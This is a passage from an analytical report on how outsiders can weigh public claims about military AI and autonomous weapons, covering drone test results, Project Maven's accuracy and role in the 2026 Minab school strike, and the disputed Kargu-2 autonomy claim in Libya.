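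Perennial's phrase "heavily contested conditions" probably refers to something real, since the second round's requirements reportedly included resistance to counter-drone defences. But neither the company's statement nor the official posts specify what kind of jamming the drones faced, how strong it was, or how many drones got through. The word "autonomous" is just as vague. Neros describes its own version more precisely, saying the drone can "fly itself to an operator-selected target". By this report's definition, that is not an autonomous weapon, because a person picks the target. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) similarly finds that drone autonomy is improving but still needs significant involvement from pilots.

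The Pentagon uses the rankings to decide how many drones to buy. Neros received an order for 14,000 and Perennial received one for 8,000, so the companies had a strong incentive to describe their results favorably.

### Why Maven's average accuracy misleads

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven come from Bloomberg, which reported in February 2024 that analysts in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, and that Maven's figure fell below 30% in snow. No newer figures of this kind seem to be public. The 2024 figures predate Maven's use of Claude, so they are poor evidence that the software the military used over Iran in 2026 was either accurate or inaccurate.

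The Maven figures still illustrate what an average can hide. Suppose a fifth of the images in the test set showed snow, and Maven scored 30% on those and 67.5% on the rest, for an average of 60%. A unit fighting through a winter in which half its images show snow would get an accuracy of about 49%, with 30% on snowy days and 67.5% on clear ones, even though the 60% was correct for the test set. Outsiders should ask for the results in each condition, and for the mix of conditions behind any single figure.

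A detection rate also leaves out false alarms. Imagine 1,000 vehicles on a road, 10 of them missile launchers. Software that finds 90% of the launchers and mislabels 2% of the other vehicles as launchers will flag 9 launchers and about 20 lorries and buses. More than two-thirds of its alerts are wrong, although a press officer could truthfully describe the software as 98% accurate.

Maven's defenders can reasonably answer that software can search far more images than analysts can. If it searches 50 times as many, it will find more tanks at 60% than the analysts will at 84%, and the analysts can check what it finds. How well that works depends on how much time they have for checking, which these percentages don't measure.

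### Failures the public learned about from reporters

In April 2025 the US Navy office that buys drone boats announced a successful demonstration of their control software and called it "a major step forward". That summer two tests went wrong, and the public learned of both from journalists. In one, a boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. In the other, off California in July, a drone boat stalled, and a second one hit it and vaulted over its deck.

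Jeans, who reported the July collision for Reuters, obtained videos of it, so there is little doubt that it happened. The cause is less certain. One anonymous person with direct knowledge blamed both accidents on software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and outside autonomy software. Two other people said DIU had since paused a contract with L3Harris, which supplied some of that software. The pause may point to a problem with the software, but agencies pause contracts for many reasons, and the Pentagon did not answer questions about it.

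The Navy and the two boat-builders, Saronic and BlackSea, declined to comment on the accidents. L3Harris said it "stands behind the safety, integrity and capability" of its product, a statement that makes no claim about what happened in July. The Pentagon's spokesperson said only that the tests were part of a "competitive and iterative approach".

Anduril gave a fuller reply when Reuters reported on its drones. In November 2025 Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* described an Air Force summary of tests in Florida that month, in which one Altius drone nosedived 8,000 feet into the ground and another spiralled down shortly afterwards. The article also reported that Russian jamming had hampered an early model of Anduril's Ghost reconnaissance drone, and that its successor, the Ghost X, had crashed near soldiers in Germany.

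A day earlier, *The Wall Street Journal* had published its own findings that drone boats running Anduril's Lattice software rejected their instructions and stopped during a Navy exercise in May. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, a hostile blog post, relays that crews were still towing the boats to shore at nine the next morning, and that the Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* puts the number at more than a dozen boats.

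"We do fail … a lot," Anduril wrote in a blog post, which Chomsky summarises in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. The company acknowledged that a software fault had left "several" boats needing a tow, and said it fixed the fault before testing resumed. The two sides agree that a software fault stopped the boats. The designers may even have intended the boats to stop when something went wrong, though idle boats are a hazard to other vessels.

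Anduril mainly argued that the incidents were few compared with the number of tests it runs. Its spokesperson called them "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests, and the blog post referred to thousands of tests a year company-wide. But two Altius crashes could be an excellent record or a terrible one, depending on the number of Altius flights. Reuters could not find out how many Altius tests had failed. Anduril must know, but it cited 2,000 hours of flying without giving the results of those flights, and a success rate can't be calculated from flight hours.

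Anduril's figures for the Ghost X have a similar weakness. The company said that one Army brigade flew nearly 400 sorties with the drone and "performed 300 percent more effectively" than units without it. The comparison is with units that had no Ghost X, so it can't show that the Ghost X is better than a rival's drone, and "effectively" needs a definition. The Army's spokesperson was more measured, praising the drone's performance in several climates but saying that units had identified problems with power in extreme cold. That admission went slightly against the Army's interest, since the Army had chosen the drone.

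Anduril also complained that the critical articles repeated the same few incidents, as if they shared sources. That is a fair warning against counting one crash several times. Its chief executive, Brian Schimpf, went further, telling Albergotti (2025), *Anduril CEO*, that established contractors were "gonna fight dirty". He may be right, but a rival's motive for passing on a test summary doesn't affect whether the drone crashed.

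### "Failure is the point of testing"

Developers are right that early tests should produce failures. Engineers test a new system to find out where it breaks, and a programme that never records a crash is probably running easy tests. Punishing companies for every failure they publish would also encourage them to hide later ones. Anduril seems to have accepted some of this reasoning already. It posted a video of its new Omen drone crashing into the dirt, captioned "developmental learnings".

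A company undermines its own account when it calls a product experimental after a crash but proven in a sales pitch. Anduril has described Altius as battle-ready and began shipping it to Ukraine in 2023, two years before the Florida crashes. On the day of the Air Force demonstration, the Pentagon announced a further purchase of Altius drones worth up to $50 million. The Florida tests may have involved a new launch method or an experimental version, which Anduril or the Air Force could confirm. If so, the failures are weak evidence about the drones already in service.

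Outsiders can also test a developer's claim to learn from failures. If it is true, the same fault should stop recurring, and the failure rate should fall from one version to the next. In one of Anduril's examples, engineers found and fixed a software fault that made the Altius launch tube recoil dangerously, and two days later the drone "flew successfully". By the table above, one successful flight supports a reliability of 5%. The engineers' understanding of the cause is better evidence, but to check it an outsider would want the fault report and the results of later flights. Albergotti thinks that if test failures are the worst anyone can say about Anduril, "it's doing very well". This may be right about the company's prospects, but a soldier needs to know how reliable the drone is.

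### Withheld results and the office that checks

Officials sometimes announce a test but withhold the result. In April 2024 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the Pentagon's long-range research, announced that AI had flown a modified F-16 in practice dogfights against a human-piloted F-16 in September 2023. DARPA said that safety pilots aboard the AI's aircraft never had to take over during the dogfights, but it declined to say who won, citing national security.

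In 2020 DARPA broadcast a simulated contest in which an AI beat an experienced F-16 pilot five to nil, but it did not publish a score for the later test in real aircraft. The AI may have done worse in the air, or DARPA may have kept a victory secret because a real aircraft's combat performance is more sensitive than a simulator's. The announcement is decent evidence that AI could fly safely at close quarters, which DARPA said it aimed to show, but it is no evidence that AI can outfight a pilot. DARPA also said the team had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, so even a published score would have described software that soon went out of date.

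The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), an office Congress created in 1983, is responsible for checking such claims about major American weapons. The armed services run the operational tests, while DOT&E approves the plans, watches the tests and reports on whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The law also limits a contractor's staff in these tests to roughly what they would do in a real war. Live-warhead flights by company pilots, as in the first Gauntlet, would be hard to reconcile with that rule if the Gauntlet were a formal operational test.

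In May 2025 Hegseth cut DOT&E from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, and ended its contractor support. He described much of its work as redundant, and the Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. The office's supporters in Congress warned that faulty weapons would reach troops. The later budget request would also cut its funding by two-thirds. Hegseth's case has some merit, because slow testing is a disadvantage when an enemy changes its jamming every few weeks. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, wants the Pentagon to modernise its testing, but warns that "gutting" its capacity to test could endanger soldiers and make them less willing to use AI.

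DOT&E's main public product is still its annual report to Congress, which covers the previous fiscal year. Since the edition for 2021, the office has also prepared a restricted version with details omitted from the public one. A reader in 2026 should first check whether the system appears in the report, because DOT&E covers the programmes on its oversight list and a cheap drone may never get on it. If it does appear, the useful parts are the number and conditions of the trials and any admission that the office had too little data for a verdict. With half the staff, the office may have to admit this more often. A lack of criticism is also weaker evidence that a weapon works well than it was before the cuts.

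The Pentagon's counter-drone task force spent a month in 2026 comparing commercial products at an exercise called Falcon Peak. Its director, Brigadier General Matthew Ross, told Vincent (2026), in *How AI agents are informing JIATF-401’s procurement plans after Falcon Peak*, that the whole department now measures such systems against common standards, which should make results easier to compare. He also said that the companies give a lot of feedback on how the task force assesses them, and that he would decide what to buy in "days, not weeks". The task force uses AI agents to sort the data and rank the products, a method Ross called "only as good as the data that goes into it". It will share the results with the armed services and other federal agencies, but Ross did not promise to publish them, so legislators would have to ask for them.

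## Judging a statement about an incident: the Minab school strike

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. More than 150 people died, most of them children. The school stood beside a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and its building had once belonged to the base.

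Nine months later, the Pentagon had still not published an account of the strike. Officials, leakers, the United Nations and Iran have made claims that bear on three separate questions: whose missile it was, why the school was a target, and what part AI played. Outsiders can be much surer about the missile's origin than about AI's role.

### What people said, and what others knew by then

The March entries below come mostly from The New York Times (2026) and The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*. The summer entries draw on the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* and Cohen's CNN story, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

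| Date in 2026 | What people said | What others knew or reported by then |
|---|---|---|
| 7 March | President Trump: "that was done by Iran" | The military's early damage assessments already pointed to the United States, according to CNN's sources |
| 8 March | Hegseth: "we're still investigating" | An Iranian news agency posted video of a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile, hitting the base next door |
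| 9 March | Trump suggested that Iran might have fired a Tomahawk | Iran has no Tomahawks |
| 11 March | Admiral Cooper: AI tools sift data, and humans make the final decisions | A preliminary US inquiry had found the United States responsible and blamed outdated data |
| 18 March | Semafor's sources: humans were to blame, not AI | Nobody had published any finding about the software |
| 19 May | Cooper: the investigation is "coming to an end" | The investigator had submitted a report in April, according to lawmakers |
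| Late June | Trump: "I don't think it was us" | Trump said he had not read the report |
| Early July | Unnamed officials: an analyst had spotted the school years earlier, and commanders bypassed warnings about old data | A defence official said the investigation was "ongoing" |
| 17 September | UN mission: "reasonable grounds" to believe the United States committed a war crime | Washington had not answered the mission's three letters |
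| Mid-September | Bloomberg's sources: staff relied too heavily on Maven | Palantir denied that its software was at fault |
| 15 October | Bloomberg's sources: the Pentagon will hold the report until after the midterm elections of 3 November | The report had been nearly complete for months, according to the same sources |
| 26 November | No report | The elections were three weeks past |

Trump's statements are weak evidence, mainly because he told reporters that he knew little. He gave the first statement as his opinion, "based on what I've seen". Two days later a reporter asked why nobody else in his administration was blaming Iran, and he answered, "Because I just don't know enough about it." He may never have received the early damage assessments.

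Hegseth did not say in his reply who fired. He added that "we never target civilians", which describes an intention and would still be true if officers had mistaken the school for a military building. Cooper's statement covered the whole campaign, and on the same day his command declined to tell The Washington Post whether AI had a role in the school strike.

### Whose missile it was

The United States almost certainly fired it. Outsiders can check several pieces of evidence:

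- Satellite imagery from about 15 minutes before the reported time of the strike shows no damage to the compound that held the school and the base. Later imagery shows hits on at least five buildings.
- The video from Iran's semi-official Mehr agency shows a Tomahawk hitting the base. The New York Times verified it, and eight munitions experts who reviewed such footage for The Washington Post thought the missile was a Tomahawk.
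- Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* adds that the investigative group Bellingcat worked out where the video was filmed, and that experts consulted by NBC News and CNN found photographs of fragments consistent with a Tomahawk.
- Neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks.

This evidence has a gap because the video shows a missile hitting the base, not the school. The fragments could also have come from the base, and the experts saw only photographs of them. In principle, American missiles could have hit the base while a stray Iranian one hit the school. Trump seemed to mean something like this when he said "there were missiles flying all over the place".

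The New York Times concluded from imagery and video that a precision strike hit the school at about the same time as the attacks on the base. It would be a remarkable coincidence for an inaccurate Iranian missile to land squarely on one building of a compound just as American missiles were striking the others.

American officials have also accepted responsibility, even though doing so hurt their own side. In March, several contradicted the president by telling reporters that the preliminary inquiry blamed the United States. Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, reports that Cooper conceded on 19 May that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. The word is cautious, but Cooper commands the forces involved and said it on the record.

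In July Trump suggested to Fox News that pictures of American missile fragments at the site could be "AI generated", but he offered no evidence of forgery. A forger would have had to match the satellite record, and could not have changed what the US Navy knew about where it had aimed its missiles. The general worry about AI-generated pictures is still reasonable. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) is illustrated with an AI-generated picture of the ruined school, and a reader who missed the caption could take it for a photograph.

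The number of missiles is less certain. Just Security counts three strikes on the school, the UN mission counts two missiles, and the Associated Press could not establish a figure. Just Security reports that the principal moved pupils into a prayer room after the first strike and that the second hit that room. The number and timing of the missiles matter because they determine whether anyone had a chance to reconsider between strikes, and only the launch records are likely to establish them.

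### Why the school was a target

The strike most likely happened because American targeting data still listed the building as part of the base. According to The New York Times, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies the armed forces with intelligence, had labelled it a military target, and officers at CENTCOM used that data to produce the coordinates.

Outsiders can check part of this. Satellite images show that between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between the school and the base, watchtowers came down and three public entrances opened. The walls were blue and pink, and a sports field was painted on the asphalt. Reuters also found the school in Iranian business listings, according to Semafor. This shows that someone who looked would have found a school, but it doesn't show what the American database contained, for which the public has only the word of unnamed officials.

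Two of their claims are easy to confuse. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a tool that had no link to the official target database. Separately, CNN's three sources, as relayed in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), said that the targeting platform carried alerts that the intelligence needed rechecking, and that senior officers bypassed these alerts for "expediency".

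The commanders were warned only that the information was old, and the note identifying a school apparently never reached them. It is therefore fair to summarize CNN's report as "the US ignored warnings", but not as "the US ignored warnings that it was a school".

These stories agree, but they aren't independent, because many of the sources seem to have learned what they knew from the same military investigation. In March, when less had leaked, the accounts varied more. One person told The Washington Post that the target list described the building as a factory. Another mentioned an arms depot in the area and did not know whether the missile had missed it or the intelligence was wrong. The satellite images, which are independent of the investigation, are the best reason to believe the later version.

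The sources may also have been protecting their own employers. Someone at the DIA would benefit if the public blamed commanders who skipped a warning, and someone at CENTCOM if it blamed the DIA's data. CNN did not say where its sources work.

A third explanation is Hegseth's cuts to the staff who try to prevent civilian harm. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation, which reported that CENTCOM's team had shrunk from ten people to one and that no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site. Congress can verify the staffing figures, but it is harder to know whether a full team would have caught the error. Wes Bryant, who used to work in the Pentagon's civilian-protection office, told the Associated Press that its list of protected sites was well known to be out of date even before the cuts.

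The UN mission concluded that the United States "intentionally targeted a school building", according to Anzalone (2026) in *UN Report*, on the campaigning site Antiwar.com. The mission had rejected the possibility that a missile aimed at the base hit the school by accident. This finding is also easy to misread, because it does not mean that anyone knew there were children inside. It fits the reports about old data, in which officers aimed at the school building itself because they thought it was military.

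The mission went further than calling the strike a mistake. According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), the mission found the school "clearly identifiable" and said the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". The mission's standard, "reasonable grounds to believe", is lower than a criminal court's. Just Security, writing before the UN report and the stories about bypassed warnings, argued that an honest error based on old data would violate the laws of war but fall well short of a war crime, which usually requires intent. The warnings weaken that argument somewhat, because officers who bypassed them knew they were taking a risk.

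The State Department said it did not consider the UN report credible. Its reply didn't identify any errors in the report, so it gave outsiders nothing to check.

### What part AI played

Outsiders have no physical evidence in this case. They also have to work out what each speaker means, because "AI contributed" can mean at least three things.

| Possible contribution | Public evidence | How likely |
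|---|---|---|
| Software wrongly identified the school as a new military target | None | Unlikely, since the building was apparently in the database already |
| Maven took the old record and recommended the site for attack | Bloomberg's unnamed sources, and general accounts of how CENTCOM used Maven | Probable |
| Staff checked the target less carefully because of Maven | Bloomberg's unnamed sources | Plausible, but hard to establish without the records |

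Officials initially said that AI was probably not to blame. Describing preliminary findings in March, less than two weeks after the strike, they told The New York Times that investigators had looked at the software and that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. A former senior defence official told The Washington Post that the site had probably been on a target list for years before anyone used Maven, and warned against concluding too quickly that AI was involved.

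Semafor's account a week later sounded more certain than its evidence justified. Much of it describes normal practice, saying that the base "would have been" a target chosen in advance and that reviewers "would have" looked at it again in the last day or two. People who know how the system normally works can say this without knowing what happened to this target. Semafor's sources also argued that AI would probably not have made the mistake, since software can compare old and new satellite images. But that argument is about what AI could have done if someone had asked it to, and the article says it is unclear whether anyone did.

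Bloomberg's September report came from people involved in the internal review, who were better placed to know. As EconoTimes and Erfan summarise it, Maven included the school site among the recommended targets for the first day. Some CENTCOM staff put too much confidence in its recommendations and expected it to flag stale intelligence, but it did not. Work on target lists, which once took hours, took minutes. Bloomberg did not report that Maven ordered or carried out the attack.

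The March and September accounts can both be true. People failed to update the database, which was human error. If Maven then turned the old record into a recommendation, and officers trusted it because it came from Maven, AI contributed to the deaths without creating the original mistake. Just Security suggested that the software may have "laundered" the old error, lending it "a false aura of analytical confidence". Lawfare makes the related point that bad data leads to bad results and AI produces them faster.

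Without the outdated label, Maven would have had no obvious reason to recommend a school. But the label might have led to the strike even without Maven. A similar error happened without modern targeting software in 1999, when the CIA used outdated maps to identify a target in Belgrade and the resulting air strike hit the Chinese embassy, killing three people. Still, without Maven, CENTCOM might not have prepared more than 1,000 targets for the first 24 hours, and its staff might have had time to look at a recent picture. Outsiders can't say how likely that is.

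CNN's sources said that the targeting platform warned about old data, but Bloomberg's said that Maven gave no such warning, though staff had expected one. The warning may have been stored in the database without appearing on Maven's screen, in which case the software's design contributed to the error, or it may have appeared and an officer clicked past it. A legislator could ask to see the school's record exactly as Maven displayed it before the strike, and when each person approved it.

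Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. This denial does not settle whether Maven recommended the school. Palantir later gave Maven the ability to re-examine intelligence and "flag inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human review missed". Erfan treats this as a fix for the gap that contributed to the strike. It may be, but a company would probably add such a feature after a disaster whether or not its product had contributed, so the update is weak evidence that Maven was at fault, though better evidence that Maven did not reliably do this before.

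Some outsiders claimed more than the evidence supported. OECD's *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, stated as fact in March that algorithmic recommendations "contributed to a mistaken attack" on the school. The summary is labeled as AI-written, and the site warns readers not to treat its contents as the OECD's official view. Bloomberg's later report makes the claim more plausible, but nobody had published good evidence for it in March.

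Erfan's headline, "Pentagon Blames AI", is wrong because the Pentagon has published no finding, and because the people who spoke to Bloomberg also blamed old intelligence and staff cuts. Press TV's *Pentagon probe finds ‘cascade of preventable failures’ behind US strike* (2026), from Iranian state television, relies on officials in the same American inquiry, so it adds no independent support.

The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed AI had helped with the targeting but a person had made the final decision. He is probably right, since nobody has reported otherwise and American procedure requires a person to approve targets. But his statement was an assessment from outside the inquiry.

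### The missing damage assessment

After a strike, the American military carries out a battle damage assessment in three stages. Cohen says the first two answer basic questions, such as whether the strike hit and damaged its intended target. In the third, analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant satellite imagery and other intelligence to work out what happened and how it affected the wider mission. After an attack on a radar station, for example, the military might establish in the early stages that the missile hit and the radar stopped working, then assess in the third whether the enemy's air defences as a whole were any weaker.

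Analysts completed the first two stages for Minab within a week, and the results indicated that the United States had hit the school. According to CNN's three sources, nobody had ordered the third stage by early July, which they called unprecedented for such a notable strike.

The Pentagon did open a separate investigation in March under a general from outside CENTCOM, and investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. The first two stages had already addressed whose missile it was, so the omission does not cast doubt on that. One of CNN's sources said that the third stage would not by itself have determined who was at fault.

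Without a full review, nobody had a second opinion. A review could have recorded which images and reports existed before the strike, and the investigation could have used it as evidence. Other commanders might also have learned from it while they were still bombing Iran. CNN's sources said CENTCOM had instead "locked down" what the interviews revealed and let only a handful of officers see it.

A US official gave CNN a different explanation. The official said the investigation was meant to replace the third stage, and that the two could not run at the same time because the case needed a body independent of any agency that might have played a role in the strike. This explanation has some merit, since the DIA reportedly supplied the faulty label and its analysts would have been reviewing their own agency's mistake.

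The reply is weaker on two points. CNN's first source said that both reviews could have happened at once "if they chose to", and the official did not explain why the reviews couldn't. The independent general delivered the findings to CENTCOM, whose own officers had approved the target, and CENTCOM still had the findings months later.

The same source suggested that Pentagon leaders may have had a motive to avoid a third-stage assessment. In 2025 one by the DIA found that American strikes had not "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, contradicting Trump, and the agency's director later lost his job. This possible motive makes the official explanation less persuasive but doesn't refute it. A legislator could test the explanation by asking for other cases in which an investigation replaced the third stage. If there are several, the official is probably right.

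Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, argues that such reviews matter for AI in particular. He says in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that a military that doesn't assess the effects of its AI-assisted operations can't tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

### What the delay is evidence of

Cooper promised in May that the findings would be public once the investigation was finished. In late June Hegseth said the report would come out "when the appropriate time is right". About two dozen Democratic senators demanded an unclassified account in July, and Mike Rounds, a Republican on the armed services and intelligence committees, told the Associated Press that Congress had not received enough information. O'Connor confirms that the findings were still unpublished on 26 November.

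Suppose, for illustration, that the Pentagon had an 80% chance of delaying a report that blamed the United States, but only a 10% chance of delaying one that cleared it. The delay would then have a likelihood ratio of 8, and it would move someone from even odds to 89% confidence that the report blames the United States. In this case the video and the leaks had already settled the matter, so the delay adds little evidence.

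The Pentagon's delay is even weaker evidence about the role of AI. A report that blamed commanders alone would embarrass the Pentagon about as much as one that also blamed Maven. If the chance of delay is 80% in the first case and 85% in the second, a delay is only 1.06 times as likely when the report also blames Maven. People who take the long silence as a sign that the Pentagon is hiding the role of AI overlook how likely the delay would be either way.

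There are also innocent reasons for delay. The official who spoke to CNN said the failures went back years and involved several layers of the military, so they needed further study. The war has continued, and a full report would describe how the United States chooses targets. But neither reason prevents the Pentagon from publishing a short summary that accepts or denies responsibility.

Bloomberg reported a less flattering explanation for the delay, the elections. According to Crust News, a partisan outlet that summarised Bloomberg's article, Hegseth's advisers told staff that the Pentagon's report would not be released until after 3 November "at the earliest". If the elections were the only obstacle, the Pentagon could have published it on 4 November. Another three weeks without publication suggests there was some other reason too, though three weeks is not long for a bureaucracy.

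The Pentagon has accounted for a strike more quickly before. On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a drone fired a Hellfire missile at a car in Kabul and killed ten civilians. The military first said it had stopped an imminent attack by Islamic State. Reporters then found the driver worked for an American aid group, and on 17 September, 19 days after the strike, the Pentagon admitted its mistake.

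The two cases aren't fully comparable. The Kabul strike was a single drone operation at the end of a war, whereas the Minab investigators had to trace more than a decade of a record's history across several agencies. That could explain why the inquiry took until April, but it is a poor explanation for withholding even a summary in November.

The Kabul case is also a reason not to prefer a prompt statement to a slow one. The Pentagon's first account there was detailed, confident and false. It has said frustratingly little about Minab, but it has not had to retract anything, whereas Trump's claim about Iran has been discredited.

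### Iranian claims and the death toll

Iran was right that an American missile hit the school, but its accusation alone was very weak evidence because it would have blamed the United States in any case. The video from Mehr was much stronger evidence because outsiders could compare it with satellite images.

Iran has also withheld evidence. It shut down the internet on the first day of the war and kept most foreign journalists out. The Associated Press heard reports of people being detained for trying to contact foreign media. One father described the explosions to The Washington Post by telephone while a media organisation linked to the government was present. He was not free to say anything he liked, but his account of the school calling parents to collect their children matches what other researchers found, which is some reason to believe it.

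The death toll needs the same care.

| Source | People killed |
|---|---|
| Hospital doctors on the first day, relayed by a resident | At least 108 bodies, probably an undercount |
| Iranian officials in March | At least 175 |
| Iranian state media, as CNN reported it | 168 children and 14 adults |
| The prosecutor in Minab | 156, including 120 pupils |
| Airwars | 157 identified, including 123 children, with a possible total of up to 168 |
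| UN mission | 157, including 123 children |

The figure of 168 became a symbol in Iran, and the national football team wore it on pins at the World Cup. Some reports give it as the number of children killed, and others as the total number of deaths. OHCHR's *Statement by UN Human Rights Chief Volker Türk* (2026) uses it for the total, citing "a reported 168 pupils, teachers, school staff" and others. The claim of 168 dead children may have started when someone mistook the total for the number of children. After months of work, Airwars could identify only 123.

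The prosecutor's count is the most credible Iranian figure because it is lower than the number the government had been promoting. It also comes with a breakdown: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. Airwars reached nearly the same total by matching names and identities in public sources. Earlier, in March, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) matched some names on victim lists to details on body bags and caskets.

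The UN mission's figures are identical to Airwars's, so it may have used the Airwars list or the same underlying records. Until someone establishes that the mission counted separately, readers should treat the two as one source. The safest figure to publish is about 157 dead, including roughly 120 children, with a note that a few victims may be missing from the lists.

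## Judging claims that a weapon acted without human control

At Minab, photographs of missile fragments helped to show which country had fired, but fragments can't show whether a person or a program chose the target. Outsiders therefore have much less evidence to use when someone claims that a drone picked its own victims, or that a human always decides.

These claims are hard to judge partly because the same drone may work in several ways. A pilot can steer it all the way to the target. A pilot can also mark a target on a screen and leave the software to finish the attack if jamming cuts the radio link. Smith's *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* reports that Ukrainian firms already field drones that do this. The drone is an autonomous weapon only in a third case, when someone sends it into an area and lets the software decide what to attack.

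Even video from the drone's own camera shows only what the drone hit, not who picked it.

### What evidence would help

| Evidence | What it can show | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|
| Mission settings and logs from the drone or its ground station | Which mode the drone was in, and what it detected | The best available, if nobody has altered them |
| Software on a recovered drone | Whether the drone could choose targets at all | Strong against autonomy if the function is missing, weak in favour if it is there |
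| Recovered camera and processor | Whether the drone could have run such software | Weak, because piloted drones can carry the same parts |
| Control-link records | Whether anyone was sending commands | Strong against autonomy if a pilot steered to the end, ambiguous if the link was silent |
| Jamming at the time | Why a link might have failed | Weak by itself |
| Operators' testimony | How they set up the mission | Good if they were present and investigators questioned them separately |
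| Video of the attack | What the drone hit | Very weak on who chose the target |

A drone with a silent radio link may still have been under human control. The pilot may have marked the target before the link failed, or may have been steering through a fibre-optic cable. Roman Svitan, a Ukrainian flight instructor, told Komersant Ukrainian that "Terminator" is software that takes over when communication is lost, not a type of drone. If he is right, an operator could launch a drone expecting to fly it and never learn which target the software selected.

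Autonomous weapons can leave less evidence than piloted ones. Gerald Mako, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge University, points out in *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) that a drone without a data link may leave no operator logs or video. If the explosion also destroys the drone's memory, the only surviving record may be the settings someone chose before launch.

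### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2, made by the Turkish state-owned company STM, is a small quadcopter that carries an explosive charge and dives at its target. In 2020 Turkey was helping Libya's UN-recognised government fight the forces of Khalifa Haftar, a commander from the country's east.

The claim that a Kargu-2 attacked people by itself comes from two paragraphs of a 548-page report by experts monitoring the Libya arms embargo for the United Nations (2021). They wrote that supply convoys and retreating fighters were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by "unmanned combat aerial vehicles or the lethal autonomous weapons systems", and gave the Kargu-2 as an example of an autonomous system. They added that these systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator, "in effect, a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

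The strongest claim in the passage is that the drones could "find" targets. That would mean they chose targets themselves, unlike a fire-and-forget missile, which follows a target that a person chose. But "capability" and "programmed to" describe what the drones could do, and the panel did not describe any particular attack in which they did it. The word "or" also leaves unclear which kind of drone struck the convoys. The government's forces also had Turkish Bayraktar TB2 drones, which crews fly by remote control, and "remotely engaged" fits those at least as well.

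The panel left out several other things that readers later supplied:

- It reported no deaths from an autonomous attack. The next paragraph mentions "significant casualties", but there the panel was writing about Haftar's air-defence systems.
- It gave no date or place. News reports settled on March 2020, probably because the government announced its offensive on 27 March. The panel's table of embargo violations dates its identification of the Kargu-2 transfer to 27 May, though the drones may have arrived earlier.
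- It gave no source for the sentence about autonomy. Aviation Week's *UN* reported that a footnote attributed the attack to a single confidential source. That footnote is attached to the following sentence, which is about the jamming of Haftar's own drones.

The panel may have been protecting a good source, or it may have taken its description from STM's marketing. The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time* relays the company's claim that the Kargu uses machine learning "to select and engage targets". If the panel relied on that claim, its description and STM's claim count as a single source, and neither is evidence of what happened in Libya.

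After the story spread, STM changed its emphasis. Its chief executive, Ozgur Guleryuz, denied that the drone attacked autonomously and referred to "a manual operator pressing a button", according to the EurAsian Times. But pressing a button could mean approving a particular target or starting a search, and someone has to press something to launch a Harpy too. It also isn't clear how much STM was denying. According to the headline of Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*, the company denied that the drone can attack autonomously, but according to the article's opening, it denied only that the drone did so in Libya. The broader denial is hard to reconcile with the marketing, but the narrower one could easily be true, since Military Africa reports, citing STM, that the drone has both autonomous and manual modes.

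STM had a commercial reason to advertise the drone's autonomy before the report and a reason to play it down afterwards, so outsiders shouldn't give either statement much weight. The notoriety doesn't seem to have hurt sales, since Guleryuz said a year later that at least 20 countries were interested in the drone.

Ismail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, also rejected the report. TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* quotes his argument that the Turkish armed forces have an unambiguous system for issuing the final order, and "therefore, there is no possibility" of an autonomous attack. His argument relies on a procedure, which soldiers can break. It also covers only Turkish forces, while the panel was writing about the forces of a Libyan government, which had Turkish advisers.

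Specialists were more careful than most headlines. Zachary Kallenborn, whose article drew attention to the passage, wrote that "if anyone was killed in an autonomous attack" it would probably be the first known case, as quoted in bne IntelliNews' *Turkey ‘possibly behind world’s first battlefield killing by autonomous combat drone’*. Legal scholars noted in the West Point Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) that the panel had not said for certain that such weapons killed anyone. *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, took the strike more or less as given but warned of "thorny definitional questions". The panel's label fits if "autonomous" covers any drone that can attack without a data link, but judging who picked the target requires knowing what the operators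 did before launch.

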